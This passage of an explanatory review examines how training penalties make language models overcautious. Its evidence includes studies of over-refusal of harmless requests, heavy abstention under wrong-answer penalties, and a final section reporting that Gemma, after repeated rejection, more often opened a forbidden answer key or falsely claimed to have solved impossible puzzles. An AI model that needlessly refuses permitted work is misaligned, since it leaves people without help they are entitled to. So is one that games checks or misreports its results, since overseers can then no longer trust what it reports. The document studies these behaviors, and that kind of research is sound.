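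Their result shows that the sign of a score can matter a lot, but in conditions that developers normally avoid, since large training runs use thousands of prompts, several answers to each and a baseline. With GRPO's formula and several answers per round, the two kinds of scoring would have produced identical advantages. Small models can also be erratic. A third model, OLMo-2-1B, learned the problem it was trained on when right answers scored 1, but it got no better at other problems.

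### Learning from mistakes alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models trained on many problems learned well from penalties alone. Behavior analysts would call these penalties punishment rather than negative reinforcement.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems, with eight answers to each. One version learned only from its right answers, which scored 1, and another only from its wrong answers, which scored −1. The researchers had to stop normalizing scores, because normalizing a group in which every score is −1 makes every advantage zero. The table gives the percentage of problems that each version solved on the first try and within 256 tries. MATH is a standard problem set, and AIME 2025 is a hard competition for high school students.

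| Training | MATH, first try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, first try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

The model trained only on penalties did about as well as the others on the first try. It also kept a wide range of solutions, so extra tries helped it more. The model trained only on rewards became more repetitive, and with 256 tries it solved fewer problems than it had before training. If penalties generally suppressed unpunished behavior, the penalized model, not the rewarded one, should have lost solutions.

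Zhu and colleagues explain this with the gradient for a single word fragment. A penalty lowers the fragment's logit in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is the fragment's probability, and raises every other fragment's logit in proportion to that other fragment's probability. The logit of a fragment the model was 99% sure of falls about a twenty-fifth as much as that of one it was 50% sure of. Penalties therefore barely change basic grammar and common phrases, and they stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

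This protection has limits. Zhu and colleagues studied only Qwen models. Performance declined after several hundred updates with penalties alone, but not when they also rewarded right answers at a tenth of the weight.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had less success with penalties alone. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. A Qwen model specialized in math improved, but less than it did with rewards and penalties together. A model derived from DeepSeek-R1 got worse. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress, and its output eventually became irrelevant and garbled because penalties kept moving probability from likely fragments of text to unlikely ones. With rewards alone, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working them out.

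Tang and colleagues also varied the weights of rewards and penalties in the math model. Doubling the weight of rewards had much the same effect as halving the weight of penalties, so the ratio mattered, not the absolute size. The model did best when penalties counted twice as much as rewards. When penalties counted for much more than that, they describe the model as "overly cautious", meaning that it kept exploring different methods and learned slowly, not that it refused. Heavier penalties also made its answers longer and more varied, whereas stock refusals are short and similar to each other.

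### What takes the place of a penalized answer

Some graders can be used to identify wrong answers but not to confirm right ones. For example, a program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong in ways the test didn't cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. On one set of problems, 21% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the available tests were wrong, and on another set, 65% were. Rewarding every program that passes would therefore reward many faulty ones.

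They penalized only the failures. To keep the model from drifting, they reduced the penalty on an answer once the model had become less likely to give it than before training. They also multiplied each penalty by the share of the model's answers to that problem that had passed. If none passed, there was no penalty, because there was no evidence that the model could give a better answer.

Across five sets of programming, logic and math problems, Qwen3-4B solved 46.9% within 16 tries before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after training with these penalties. The gain came mostly from more varied answers. On one set of programming problems, the penalized model solved 27% on the first try, compared with 37% for the GRPO model, but 67% within 512 tries, compared with 49%. The penalties worked less well when Xu and colleagues did not adjust them for the share of answers that had passed.

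Xu and colleagues warn that learning from failures alone is delicate, because a penalty specifies what to avoid but not which outputs should become more likely instead. Behavior analysts such as Sidman have long similarly objected that punishment stops a behavior without teaching another to replace it.

A punished rat can stop pressing and do very little, but a model has to write something. Because the probabilities of its possible answers sum to one, penalizing one answer makes others more likely, whether or not the grader would approve of them. In Zhu and colleagues' models, those other answers were often right, probably because Qwen models were already good at mathematics. In Tang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B-Base, they were eventually gibberish. On a risky prompt, they could be safe help, a refusal or another harmful answer. A refusal is the closest a model comes to not responding, but a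 penalty leads to refusal only if refusing was already fairly likely or has some other advantage over safe help.

### When penalties hold back correct answers

Penalizing a wrong answer can also hold back a right one. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when training makes a correct answer less likely or only slightly more likely, although the answer itself had a positive advantage. In symbols,

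log π_after(y⁺) < log π_before(y⁺) + ε

where y⁺ is the correct answer and ε is zero or a small positive number.

They showed this in three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. Each model wrote eight answers to every math question, and they kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each question, they started from the original weights, made one GRPO update and measured how much more likely the correct answers had become. Some correct answers gained very little in all three models, and in the DeepSeek model a substantial share became less likely.

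When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the probability of most correct answers rose much more, often several times as much. For a few it rose less, so penalties sometimes help correct answers.

The cause is similarity between right and wrong answers. A small update changes the log probability of a correct answer by approximately

η Σ Aᵢ g(y⁺) · g(yᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of answer yᵢ, g is the gradient of an answer's log probability and η is again the step size. Refusal spreads between similar prompts through the same kind of dot product, but here the spread is between answers to a single prompt. A wrong answer has a negative advantage, so the more its gradient resembles that of the correct answer, the more its penalty takes away from the correct answer.

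One question was, in effect, how many odd prime numbers are less than 30, and the correct answer is nine. One of the models listed the primes correctly and explained correctly which of them to count, but then left out 29 and answered eight. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the penalty also fell on words such as "odd" and "prime", which the correct answer needed. The smallest gains were typically on questions where the answers marked wrong were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format.

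To fix this, Deng and colleagues estimated how much penalizing each fragment of a wrong answer limited the rise in probability of correct answers, and they reduced the penalty on the fragments with the largest effect. The probability of correct answers then consistently rose more, and average accuracy on five math tests also improved. Reducing the penalty on the same number of randomly chosen fragments helped only modestly, so choosing the right fragments mattered more than reducing the total penalty.

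| Model | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with selective penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% |

Removing the penalties altogether was worse than leaving them alone. It lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.1% to 39.8%.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, argue that the problem is greater in methods that give penalties extra weight, such as the one Zhu and colleagues recommend. They compare the model's internal representations of right and wrong answers and reduce the penalty on the parts of wrong answers that resemble right ones. With Qwen3-4B, their method averaged 57.0% accuracy on six math tests, compared with 52.1% for Zhu and colleagues' method. Because their method also discourages long answers, the change in penalties may not account for the whole gain.

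The overlap between right and wrong answers can also be useful. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual fragments through GRPO updates. The probabilities of nearly half the fragments moved in the opposite direction from their answer's advantage, so many fragments of wrong answers became more likely and many of right answers became less likely. Fragments influenced one another mainly when they were identical and the model was unsure of both.

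Cheng and colleagues propose that rewards and penalties largely cancel for the material that right and wrong answers share, so training acts mainly on the parts that differ. Consistent with this, training on right answers alone mostly strengthened formatting and stock phrases, while training on both strengthened words that carry the reasoning. When they put right and wrong answers into separate updates, performance dropped substantially. When they kept answers to the same question together and balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers, average accuracy on six math tests rose from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary training had collapsed.

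### How far this resembles generalized suppression

Lazy likelihood displacement has some of the main features of generalized suppression, none of which require fear. Penalties for one response also hold back an unpenalized one, more so when the two are similar, and better-targeted penalties reduce the effect.

Much of the penalties' effect on correct answers is too weak to count as suppression, however. Suppression means a drop from an earlier level, as when a rat stops pressing an unpunished lever. Many of the correct answers in Deng and colleagues' study still became more likely, though by less than they would have without the penalties. Only the answers that became less likely fit the definition, and Deng and colleagues measured those drops after one update, not over a full training run.

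The two-lever experiments are also the wrong comparison, because pressing one lever is a separate action from pressing the other, whereas right and wrong answers to a math question share whole steps. A closer parallel would be a rat that has to run down the same corridor to reach either lever and starts to avoid the corridor because one lever brings shocks.

Displacement also occurs without negative scores. Deng and colleagues found it when they scored right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, so wrong answers were penalized only in the sense that they scored below the group's average. A developer would therefore not prevent displacement by avoiding negative scores.

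But the same overlap could encourage refusals. Safe help with a chemistry question shares many words and steps with harmful help, whereas a refusal shares almost none with either. In the earlier example, the model gives harmful help 60% of the time, safe help 30% and refusals 10%. If its logits for the two kinds of help also have ten adjustable numbers in common, the penalty for harmful help lowers each of those numbers by 0.1, which takes another full point off both logits. The probability of refusal then rises to 0.27, compared with 0.12 without the overlap, while harmful help falls to 0.36 and safe help rises to 0.37.

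This calculation uses an invented model, and the experiments on displacement used math questions, where refusing was not a serious alternative. To find out whether the effect occurs in practice, researchers would have to penalize harmful answers and measure how the probabilities of safe help and refusal change on the same prompts. If the overlap between harmful and safe answers causes the refusals, then not penalizing the words and steps they share should reduce refusals without making harmful answers more common.

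## How unequal costs and lost experience produce caution without fear

A model can also refuse when helping would be safe, because a mistaken refusal carries a smaller penalty than mistaken help. In Sidman's example, physicians under the Code of Hammurabi could lose their hands if an important patient died, but lost only a fee if they turned the patient away. Even a physician who felt no fear could compare the two losses and decide to turn away the very ill.

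### The refusal threshold

Suppose that helping with a harmful request costs H, refusing a harmless one costs R, and the right response to either costs nothing. If a request has a probability p of being harmful, helping has an expected cost of pH and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Refusing is cheaper when

p > R / (R + H)

If H is 9 and R is 1, the threshold is 0.1. Take 100 requests that each have a 20% chance of being harmful. Helping with all of them brings a total penalty of about 180 (20 × 9), and refusing them all brings about 80 (80 × 1). Refusing them all therefore has the lower penalty, although it rejects about 80 harmless requests to stop about 20 harmful ones. If R is zero, refusing has the lower expected penalty whenever there is any suspicion of harm.

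A learner can over-refuse in this way while estimating every probability correctly. Raising R would make it refuse less, and so would better information. If it could tell which 20 of the 100 requests were harmful, it would refuse only those, even if the rewards and penalties stayed the same.

The loss from holding back affects animals too. Fear presumably made the rats in Stein, Sidman and Brady's experiment stop pressing, but the food they stood to lose limited how long they stopped.

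The same rule applies to hedging. If a grader takes off 19 points for leaving out a needed warning and 1 point for adding an unnecessary one, a warning raises the expected score whenever there is more than a 5% chance that the reader needs it. If the grader takes nothing off for unnecessary warnings, leaving one out never improves the score, even when the reader is very unlikely to need it.

The formula assumes that training responds to the size of the penalties, but not every method does. With GRPO, the size of a penalty makes no difference when a prompt has only two possible scores. If the model cannot tell a group of requests apart, training then makes it refuse them more often when over half of those in the training data are harmful, whatever the values of H and R. A developer who collects many harmful prompts about explosives and few harmless ones could therefore produce over-refusal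 even with equal penalties for both mistakes.

### Penalties for wrong answers

"I don't know" is to a wrong answer what refusal is to harmful help. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 3 points when t is 0.75 and 9 points when t is 0.9.

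In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests should state such a threshold in the prompt. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. As Moon (2026) explains in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a guess then never scores worse than an abstention. The threshold is zero, so the rule predicts that a model will guess however unsure it is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule with smaller numbers. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. This scoring gives a model a reason to abstain when it is unsure, but it doesn't ensure that the model knows how likely it is to be right.

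In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-1.7B with different penalties for wrong answers. The task was logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when confidence was above λ/(1 + λ). The copies were trained with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 and were otherwise almost identical.

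Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained, and 84% of its answers were right. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, and 95% of the answers it gave were right. With a penalty of 10, more than 99% were right. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

Unequal costs explain most of this, but probably not the last result. With a penalty of 20, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above about 95%. The copy with a penalty of 10 was right more often than that on the puzzles it chose to answer, so a model of this size can find puzzles worth answering even with a penalty of 20.

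The change was more gradual for the larger Qwen3.5-4B on difficult math problems. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. Right answers fell from about 89% to about 63%, so the model lost roughly three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. A user who can easily check the answers would find the same model too cautious.

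Telling a model about a penalty has much less effect than training it with one. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. On grade-school math problems, the models still almost never abstained, and their error rates hardly changed. They also trained one model on math problems with a penalty that was stated in each prompt and varied between prompts. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 percentage points across models that were each trained with a single penalty.

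Moon found that the wording of a prompt can affect abstention far more than the penalty it describes. He tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, abstention had little room to rise, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention had more room to rise, but the same change in threshold lowered it by 5.5 points.

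Moon also fine-tuned one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but when he also asked it to keep the reply to a few words, it answered at least 93%.

The threshold rule therefore describes which behavior scores best, but a model can come close to that behavior in training without weighing any costs. It may instead have learned to abstain when certain words appear. If over-refusal begins with unequal costs, it could persist as a learned response to wording. In that case, a user could not remove it by explaining that refusals are costly.

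### Making refusals cost something

If models over-refuse because training penalizes refusals only lightly, penalizing them more should reduce over-refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the scoring in this direction for GPT-5. Earlier models such as o3 had learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse, and small differences in wording could change the result. For example, o3 fully answered a question about igniting a fireworks charge from a distance when it read like an engineering problem, but refused a request for the same information that sounded slightly more suspicious.

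The new method scores the answer instead of the request. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives and a clear explanation. Suppose a full answer with dangerous details scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while general guidance without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The refusal is still better than the dangerous answer, but it is no longer the best choice for a model that is unsure what the user wants.

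Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3. Human reviewers rated answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illegal activity, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe: refusal training, safe-completions | Judged more helpful: refusal training, safe-completions |
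|---|---|---|
| Matched experimental models | 87%, 90% | 30%, 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85%, 90% | 32%, 56% |

The matched models are better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, which differ in many other ways. An automated grader also rated the matched safe-completion model as more helpful, but the gain was small on harmless prompts. Most of it came on malicious prompts, where a refusal with advice scores higher than a bare refusal. The method also included new example answers for supervised fine-tuning, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

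Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, explicitly scored needless refusals. On harmful prompts, a safe answer earned 1.5 points and an unsafe one earned nothing. On harmless prompts that sounded sensitive, a helpful answer earned 1.5 points and a refusal earned 0.5. Helping with a harmful prompt therefore lost 1.5 points and refusing a harmless one lost 1, so refusing had the higher expected score when the probability of harm was above 0.4. There were about five sensitive-sounding harmless prompts for every two harmful ones.

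The models could look up safety rules while working on an answer. They first learned to do this by imitating examples, and then went through reinforcement learning with these scores. The table gives averages over several tests.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, before and after reinforcement learning | Harmful prompts handled safely, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3%, 6.0% | 96.0%, 98.9% |
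| Qwen3-8B | 15.0%, 4.3% | 97.2%, 99.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0%, 5.8% | 97.6%, 98.6% |

Reinforcement learning brought over-refusal back to about its level before any of this safety training, when the three models handled only 66% to 74% of harmful prompts safely. Low scores for harmful answers therefore don't have to make a model refuse more harmless requests. No model in the experiment was trained without the penalty for needless refusals, so we can't tell whether that penalty caused the improvement.

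Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to improve how a small model, SEAR-1.5B, judges ambiguous requests. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful interpretations, up to a limit, and separately rewarded the final answer for being safe. The idea was that a model that has worked through a harmful reading can better recognize when a request has a harmless one. They also mixed in harmless prompts and rewarded helpful answers to them, because a model trained only on harmful prompts can score well by refusing everything.

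A single score combined the rate of resisting attacks and the rate of answering harmless prompts, with 1 as the best possible result. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for a model that received one shared reward for its reasoning and answer, and 0.892 for a model rewarded only for its final answers. In an early version of the shared-reward training, harmful reasoning kept increasing and spread to harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.

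The models trained on the same harmless prompts, so the gain probably came from better judgment of the requests, not from a larger penalty for refusing. The combined score doesn't show how much of the gain came from less over-refusal. The method also deliberately teaches a model to reason about how to cause harm, which is a risk if the final answer isn't safe.

### Stacked penalties in a small model

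*RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, August 2025) can look like a case of a model becoming timid under too many penalties. It trained a model with half a billion weights to write social media posts about news articles. Posts scored higher if they resembled posts that had done well. They lost points for copying the prompt, repeating phrases, following obvious patterns, being empty or being too similar to one another, and one post could incur several of these penalties at once.

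The model ended up repeating familiar text, including its own instructions. Krishnan and Evans concluded that it had learned to avoid penalties instead of earning rewards, because anything creative risked several penalties at once. They cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and recommend capping the total possible penalty at half of a typical reward.

Their figures are inconsistent. They give −0.85 as the largest total penalty in the original system, but later say they reduced the largest total from −2.8 to −0.85. The penalties they list add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, so these may be the reduced values. Typical rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8, so even a total of 0.85 breaks their rule.

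The explanation also has a gap, because copying the prompt was one of the behaviors the researchers penalized. They did not train a second copy that differed only in having smaller penalties, and they rewrote the instructions as well. Very small models often fall into repetition, so this case is weak evidence that the penalties caused the problem.

### The hot stove effect

Unequal costs can make a learner avoid a good option even if it knows exactly how good the option is. A learner can also avoid a good option because it stopped trying it before learning how good it is. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

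Suppose an option gains 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise, while doing nothing yields 0. The option yields 0.2 per try on average, so 100 tries should yield about 20. A learner that gives up after its first loss makes only 2.5 tries on average and gains an average total of 0.5. Forty percent of such learners lose on the first try and quit with the impression that the option always loses.

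If each learner estimates the option's value by averaging its own payoffs, the mean estimate is −0.22. Although the learners recorded every payoff correctly, on average they mistook a good option for a bad one. Even a more patient learner, which gives up only when its running total falls below zero, will abandon the option two times out of three if it has unlimited time.

The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. A learner that overrates a bad option keeps choosing it and so discovers that it is bad.

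Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that trying an option less after a bad start is enough to bias a learner's estimate of it downward, even if the learner never gives it up completely. In his example, the payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is not. The expected final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

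The bias arises because a bad start gets more weight in the final average. If the first two payoffs average 1, ten more payoffs dilute them, and the final average is expected to be 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, only one more payoff dilutes them, and the expected final average is −2/3. For k first tries, followed by h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, the expected error is

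−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + h)(k + l))

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The error is larger when payoffs vary more, and it disappears if the learner makes the same number of further tries either way.

Denrell proved that the average belief is too low for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better start always leads to more tries. Ideal reasoners, who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, are right on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow normal distributions, more than half of these reasoners end up with beliefs that are too low, balanced by a smaller number whose beliefs are much too high.

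Simple reinforcement learners can come to avoid the better option indefinitely. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, describe a learner that chooses between a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average. The learning rate α is the weight it gives to its latest payoff, and β is how strongly it favors whichever option currently looks better. In the long run it prefers the safe option if

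α(β + 1) > 2

With β at 5, a learner comes to prefer the risky option if its α is 0.2, but the safe one if its α is 0.6. The learner with the higher α overreacts to each bad payoff and then rarely tries the risky option again. In simulations, a moderate tendency to copy other learners made this less likely, because it led learners back to the risky option.

People sometimes hold on to false impressions in this way, though the evidence is mixed. In *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026), about 600 people drew balls from two bags with identical contents. An uneven set of early draws made one bag look better, and people then chose freely 84 times. When the balls could win points, the false impression had faded by the end. When the balls could only lose points and losses were rare, people still thought, on average, that the bags differed by 7 percentage points. The effect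 is small, and the corresponding group that could win points ended at 4 percentage points, so the experiments don't clearly show that losses are worse than missed gains.

Animals can keep avoiding something long after the danger has gone. Most of Church's cats refused to eat in the apparatus for months after their last shock or blast of air. Honig and Slivka's pigeons never stopped pecking completely, and they recovered once the shocks ended. The hot stove effect predicts this difference, because the pigeons could discover that pecking had become safe, while cats that refused to eat couldn't learn that eating was safe again. But the cats may also have been more frightened, so the comparison doesn't separate lost experience from fear.

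Fear and lost experience can work together. In *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018) describe a woman who avoided coffee shops because she believed everyone there dressed well and people would mock her clothes. Her therapist encouraged her to test the belief, so she stood outside a coffee shop for an hour and saw that most customers dressed casually. She then found the courage to start going in. Moutoussis and colleagues point out that avoidance can slow the correction of a false belief but can't make the belief stronger. The hot stove effect therefore explains why caution lasts, but not how it began.

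### How a model could get stuck refusing

Developers choose the prompts used to train a language model, so the model cannot avoid a prompt the way a cat avoids a feeding place. But the model's own probabilities determine which answers it writes, and a grader can score only those answers. If the model never writes a helpful answer to a harmless prompt, training cannot show that helping would have scored better.

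With GRPO, this can stop learning on a prompt altogether, because a group of refusals with identical scores doesn't change the weights, no matter how large the penalty for needless refusal is. The table shows how often this would happen with eight answers per prompt.

| Probability of a helpful answer | Chance that none of the eight answers helps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

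A model could therefore learn to refuse certain requests early in training, from examples or because harmful answers were heavily penalized, and keep refusing them after the developers corrected the penalties. This is an inference from how the method works. None of the experiments described here tested it on refusals of harmless requests, though several found something similar in other behavior.

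The puzzle models are the closest case. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to about 10% by step 300. The model still attempted about 3% of easy puzzles at the peak, so successful attempts could earn more than abstaining. With a penalty of 20, abstention became universal. If attempts disappeared before the model was good enough to score better by attempting than by abstaining, every answer would have scored 0 and training would not have brought the attempts back.

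The collapse may have another cause. Answers in the wrong format, including those that ran too long, lost half as many points as wrong answers, so raising the penalty for wrong answers also made long attempts riskier. Moon cites Che and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning with an option to abstain also collapsed into constant abstention.

In an earlier run with Krishnan and Evans's small model, learning stopped after about 100 steps because all eight posts for an article were identical, usually just the title and a link, and received identical scores. They suggest that the model treated the resulting lack of updates as safe. But a zero update leaves the model's existing answers unchanged, so it cannot draw the model toward a particular answer.

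Wang and colleagues found that a small penalty can eliminate a behavior. Their Qwen3-4B often looked up safety rules unnecessarily, so they deducted 0.1 points, out of a possible 1.5, whenever it did so on a harmless but sensitive prompt. In fewer than 50 steps, it stopped looking up the rules on such prompts altogether, although they had wanted it to look them up selectively.

GRPO's formula may explain why so small a penalty had a large effect. If four answers score 1.5 and four otherwise equal ones score 1.4, their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if the penalty were ten times as large. Similarly, weak shocks had little effect on pecking when Azrin's pigeons had no way to escape, but the pigeons escaped from the same shocks when they could. In both cases a mild penalty was enough because an alternative with little downside was available.

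A model stuck refusing a prompt can recover in ways that an isolated animal cannot. It uses the same weights for every prompt, so helpful answers to similar prompts can make it more likely to help with this one. Developers can add examples of helpful answers, as Xue and colleagues did with just 248. They can also score refusals by how useful they are, as OpenAI did, so that a group of refusals rarely gets identical scores. If they don't subtract a baseline from the scores, a negative score makes a refusal less likely even when every answer in the group is a refusal.

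To test whether lost experience keeps over-refusal going, researchers could start with a model that refuses some harmless prompts almost every time. They would train two copies with the same penalty for needless refusals and add a few helpful answers to the groups of sampled responses for only one copy. If the model over-refused only because needless refusals were penalized too little, the new penalty should reduce over-refusal in both copies. If it over-refused because it rarely produced helpful answers to learn from, only the copy with the added answers should improve much.

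## Distress-like behavior in models that are told they are wrong

Unequal penalties and lost experience can make a model overcautious without anything like fear, but this doesn't show that models lack such a state. Some models write as though in distress when a user keeps telling them they are wrong. Researchers have also found patterns of internal activity in models that correspond to emotions and affect their behavior. If one of these patterns made models refuse harmless requests, over-refusal would be closer to what happens in frightened rats than those two explanations imply.

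### Repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks and rejected every answer. Most of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, though the researchers falsely told the models that one type had a solution. The rest were simple questions and requests from real users. The rejections were usually neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), but some were insulting, disappointed or sarcastic. A judge model scored the negative emotion in each reply from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong distress. On 78% of a sample of replies, a second judge model's score was within one point of the first's.

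The models, all from 2025, included Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. On puzzles with seven rejections, Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first reply to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of these conversations reached strong distress, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Some of Gemma's replies became incoherent text in capitals and crying emojis. The Gemini models criticized themselves harshly but stayed coherent.

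Rejection raised distress scores more than being stuck did. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue" or "Okay", the average score stayed at about 1.7 on the puzzles and 0.2 on users' requests. Gemma's own earlier replies also contributed to its distress. When those replies were hidden and the rejections left in place, about 14% of its replies showed strong distress by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the full conversation. Gemma was therefore partly continuing a pattern it had started, much as Kim and Kim's base model over-refused when its prompt contained a few stock refusals.

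Soligo and colleagues also had models continue partly written replies before and after the training that turns them into assistants. When the opening was neutral, Gemma expressed strong distress in 2% of continuations before this training and 6% after it. Qwen and OLMo never did so after the training. Across all the openings, the training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. The researchers couldn't tell which part of Gemma's training was responsible because they had no access to its details.

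They then tried to make Gemma calmer. Training it to imitate 650 calm replies didn't help. Preference training on 280 pairs, each a distressed and a calm reply to the same puzzle, cut the share of strongly distressed replies from 35% to 0.3%. A measure of emotion in the model's middle layers also fell, so the training apparently changed more than the wording. The model did no worse on tests of math, science and reasoning.

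Preference training is close to a penalty for the rejected replies. Here it reduced distress on puzzles and also on users' requests that the training pairs didn't cover. But when the model had to continue an extremely distressed reply from near its end, 38% of its continuations were still strongly distressed.

### Whether frustration changes anything else

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma's frustration affects its behavior. They compared each difficult conversation with a control that had the same task and number of turns but nothing meant to frustrate the model. The table shows a judge model's average frustration scores, again from 0 to 10, for 12 scenarios of each kind.

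| Conversation | Rejections | Difficult version | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Dismissive user who keeps changing the goal | 7 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| User in a personal crisis | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The largest increase, 4.25 points, came from only four rejections of ordinary requests, and the score rose in all 12 scenarios. On the puzzles, it rose in nine scenarios and fell in two.

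Jhaveri and colleagues also used probes, which estimate a state from a model's internal activity, and a questionnaire about negative feelings. These indicators also moved toward distress, but they peaked in different situations. The frustration probe did not rise significantly on the puzzles, although the judge rated those replies as highly frustrated. The questionnaire scores were highest with the dismissive user. The desperation probe peaked when the user was in crisis, so it may have been responding to the user's desperation. When the conversation turned to an unrelated question about a refrigerator, the judge's frustration ratings fell almost to zero, but the questionnaire scores stayed high.

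Jhaveri and colleagues interpret the disagreement among the indicators as reflecting a family of related states. The indicators would also disagree if some of them measured entirely different things. Either way, a high score on one indicator is weak evidence about the others.

Gemma misbehaved more often after being rejected. In 72 new scenarios, the model received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave. It could open a forbidden answer key, claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, agree with something false or give up. It misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

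The probes predicted this misbehavior, but the frustration visible in the text did not. Each standard deviation increase in either probe was associated with about 31% higher odds of misbehaving. However, rejection also gives a model a reason to open the answer key that is unrelated to frustration, because after seven failures it has good evidence that its own methods don't work. Pushing the model's internal activity toward desperation reduced misbehavior by 4 points, the same as pushing it in a random direction. The pushes were small, so this is only weak evidence that desperation wasn't the cause.

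The effect did not carry over to a different task. After being rejected, Gemma was no worse at repairing mistakes in arithmetic solutions. To closely parallel conditioned suppression, rejection would have to affect unrelated work like this.

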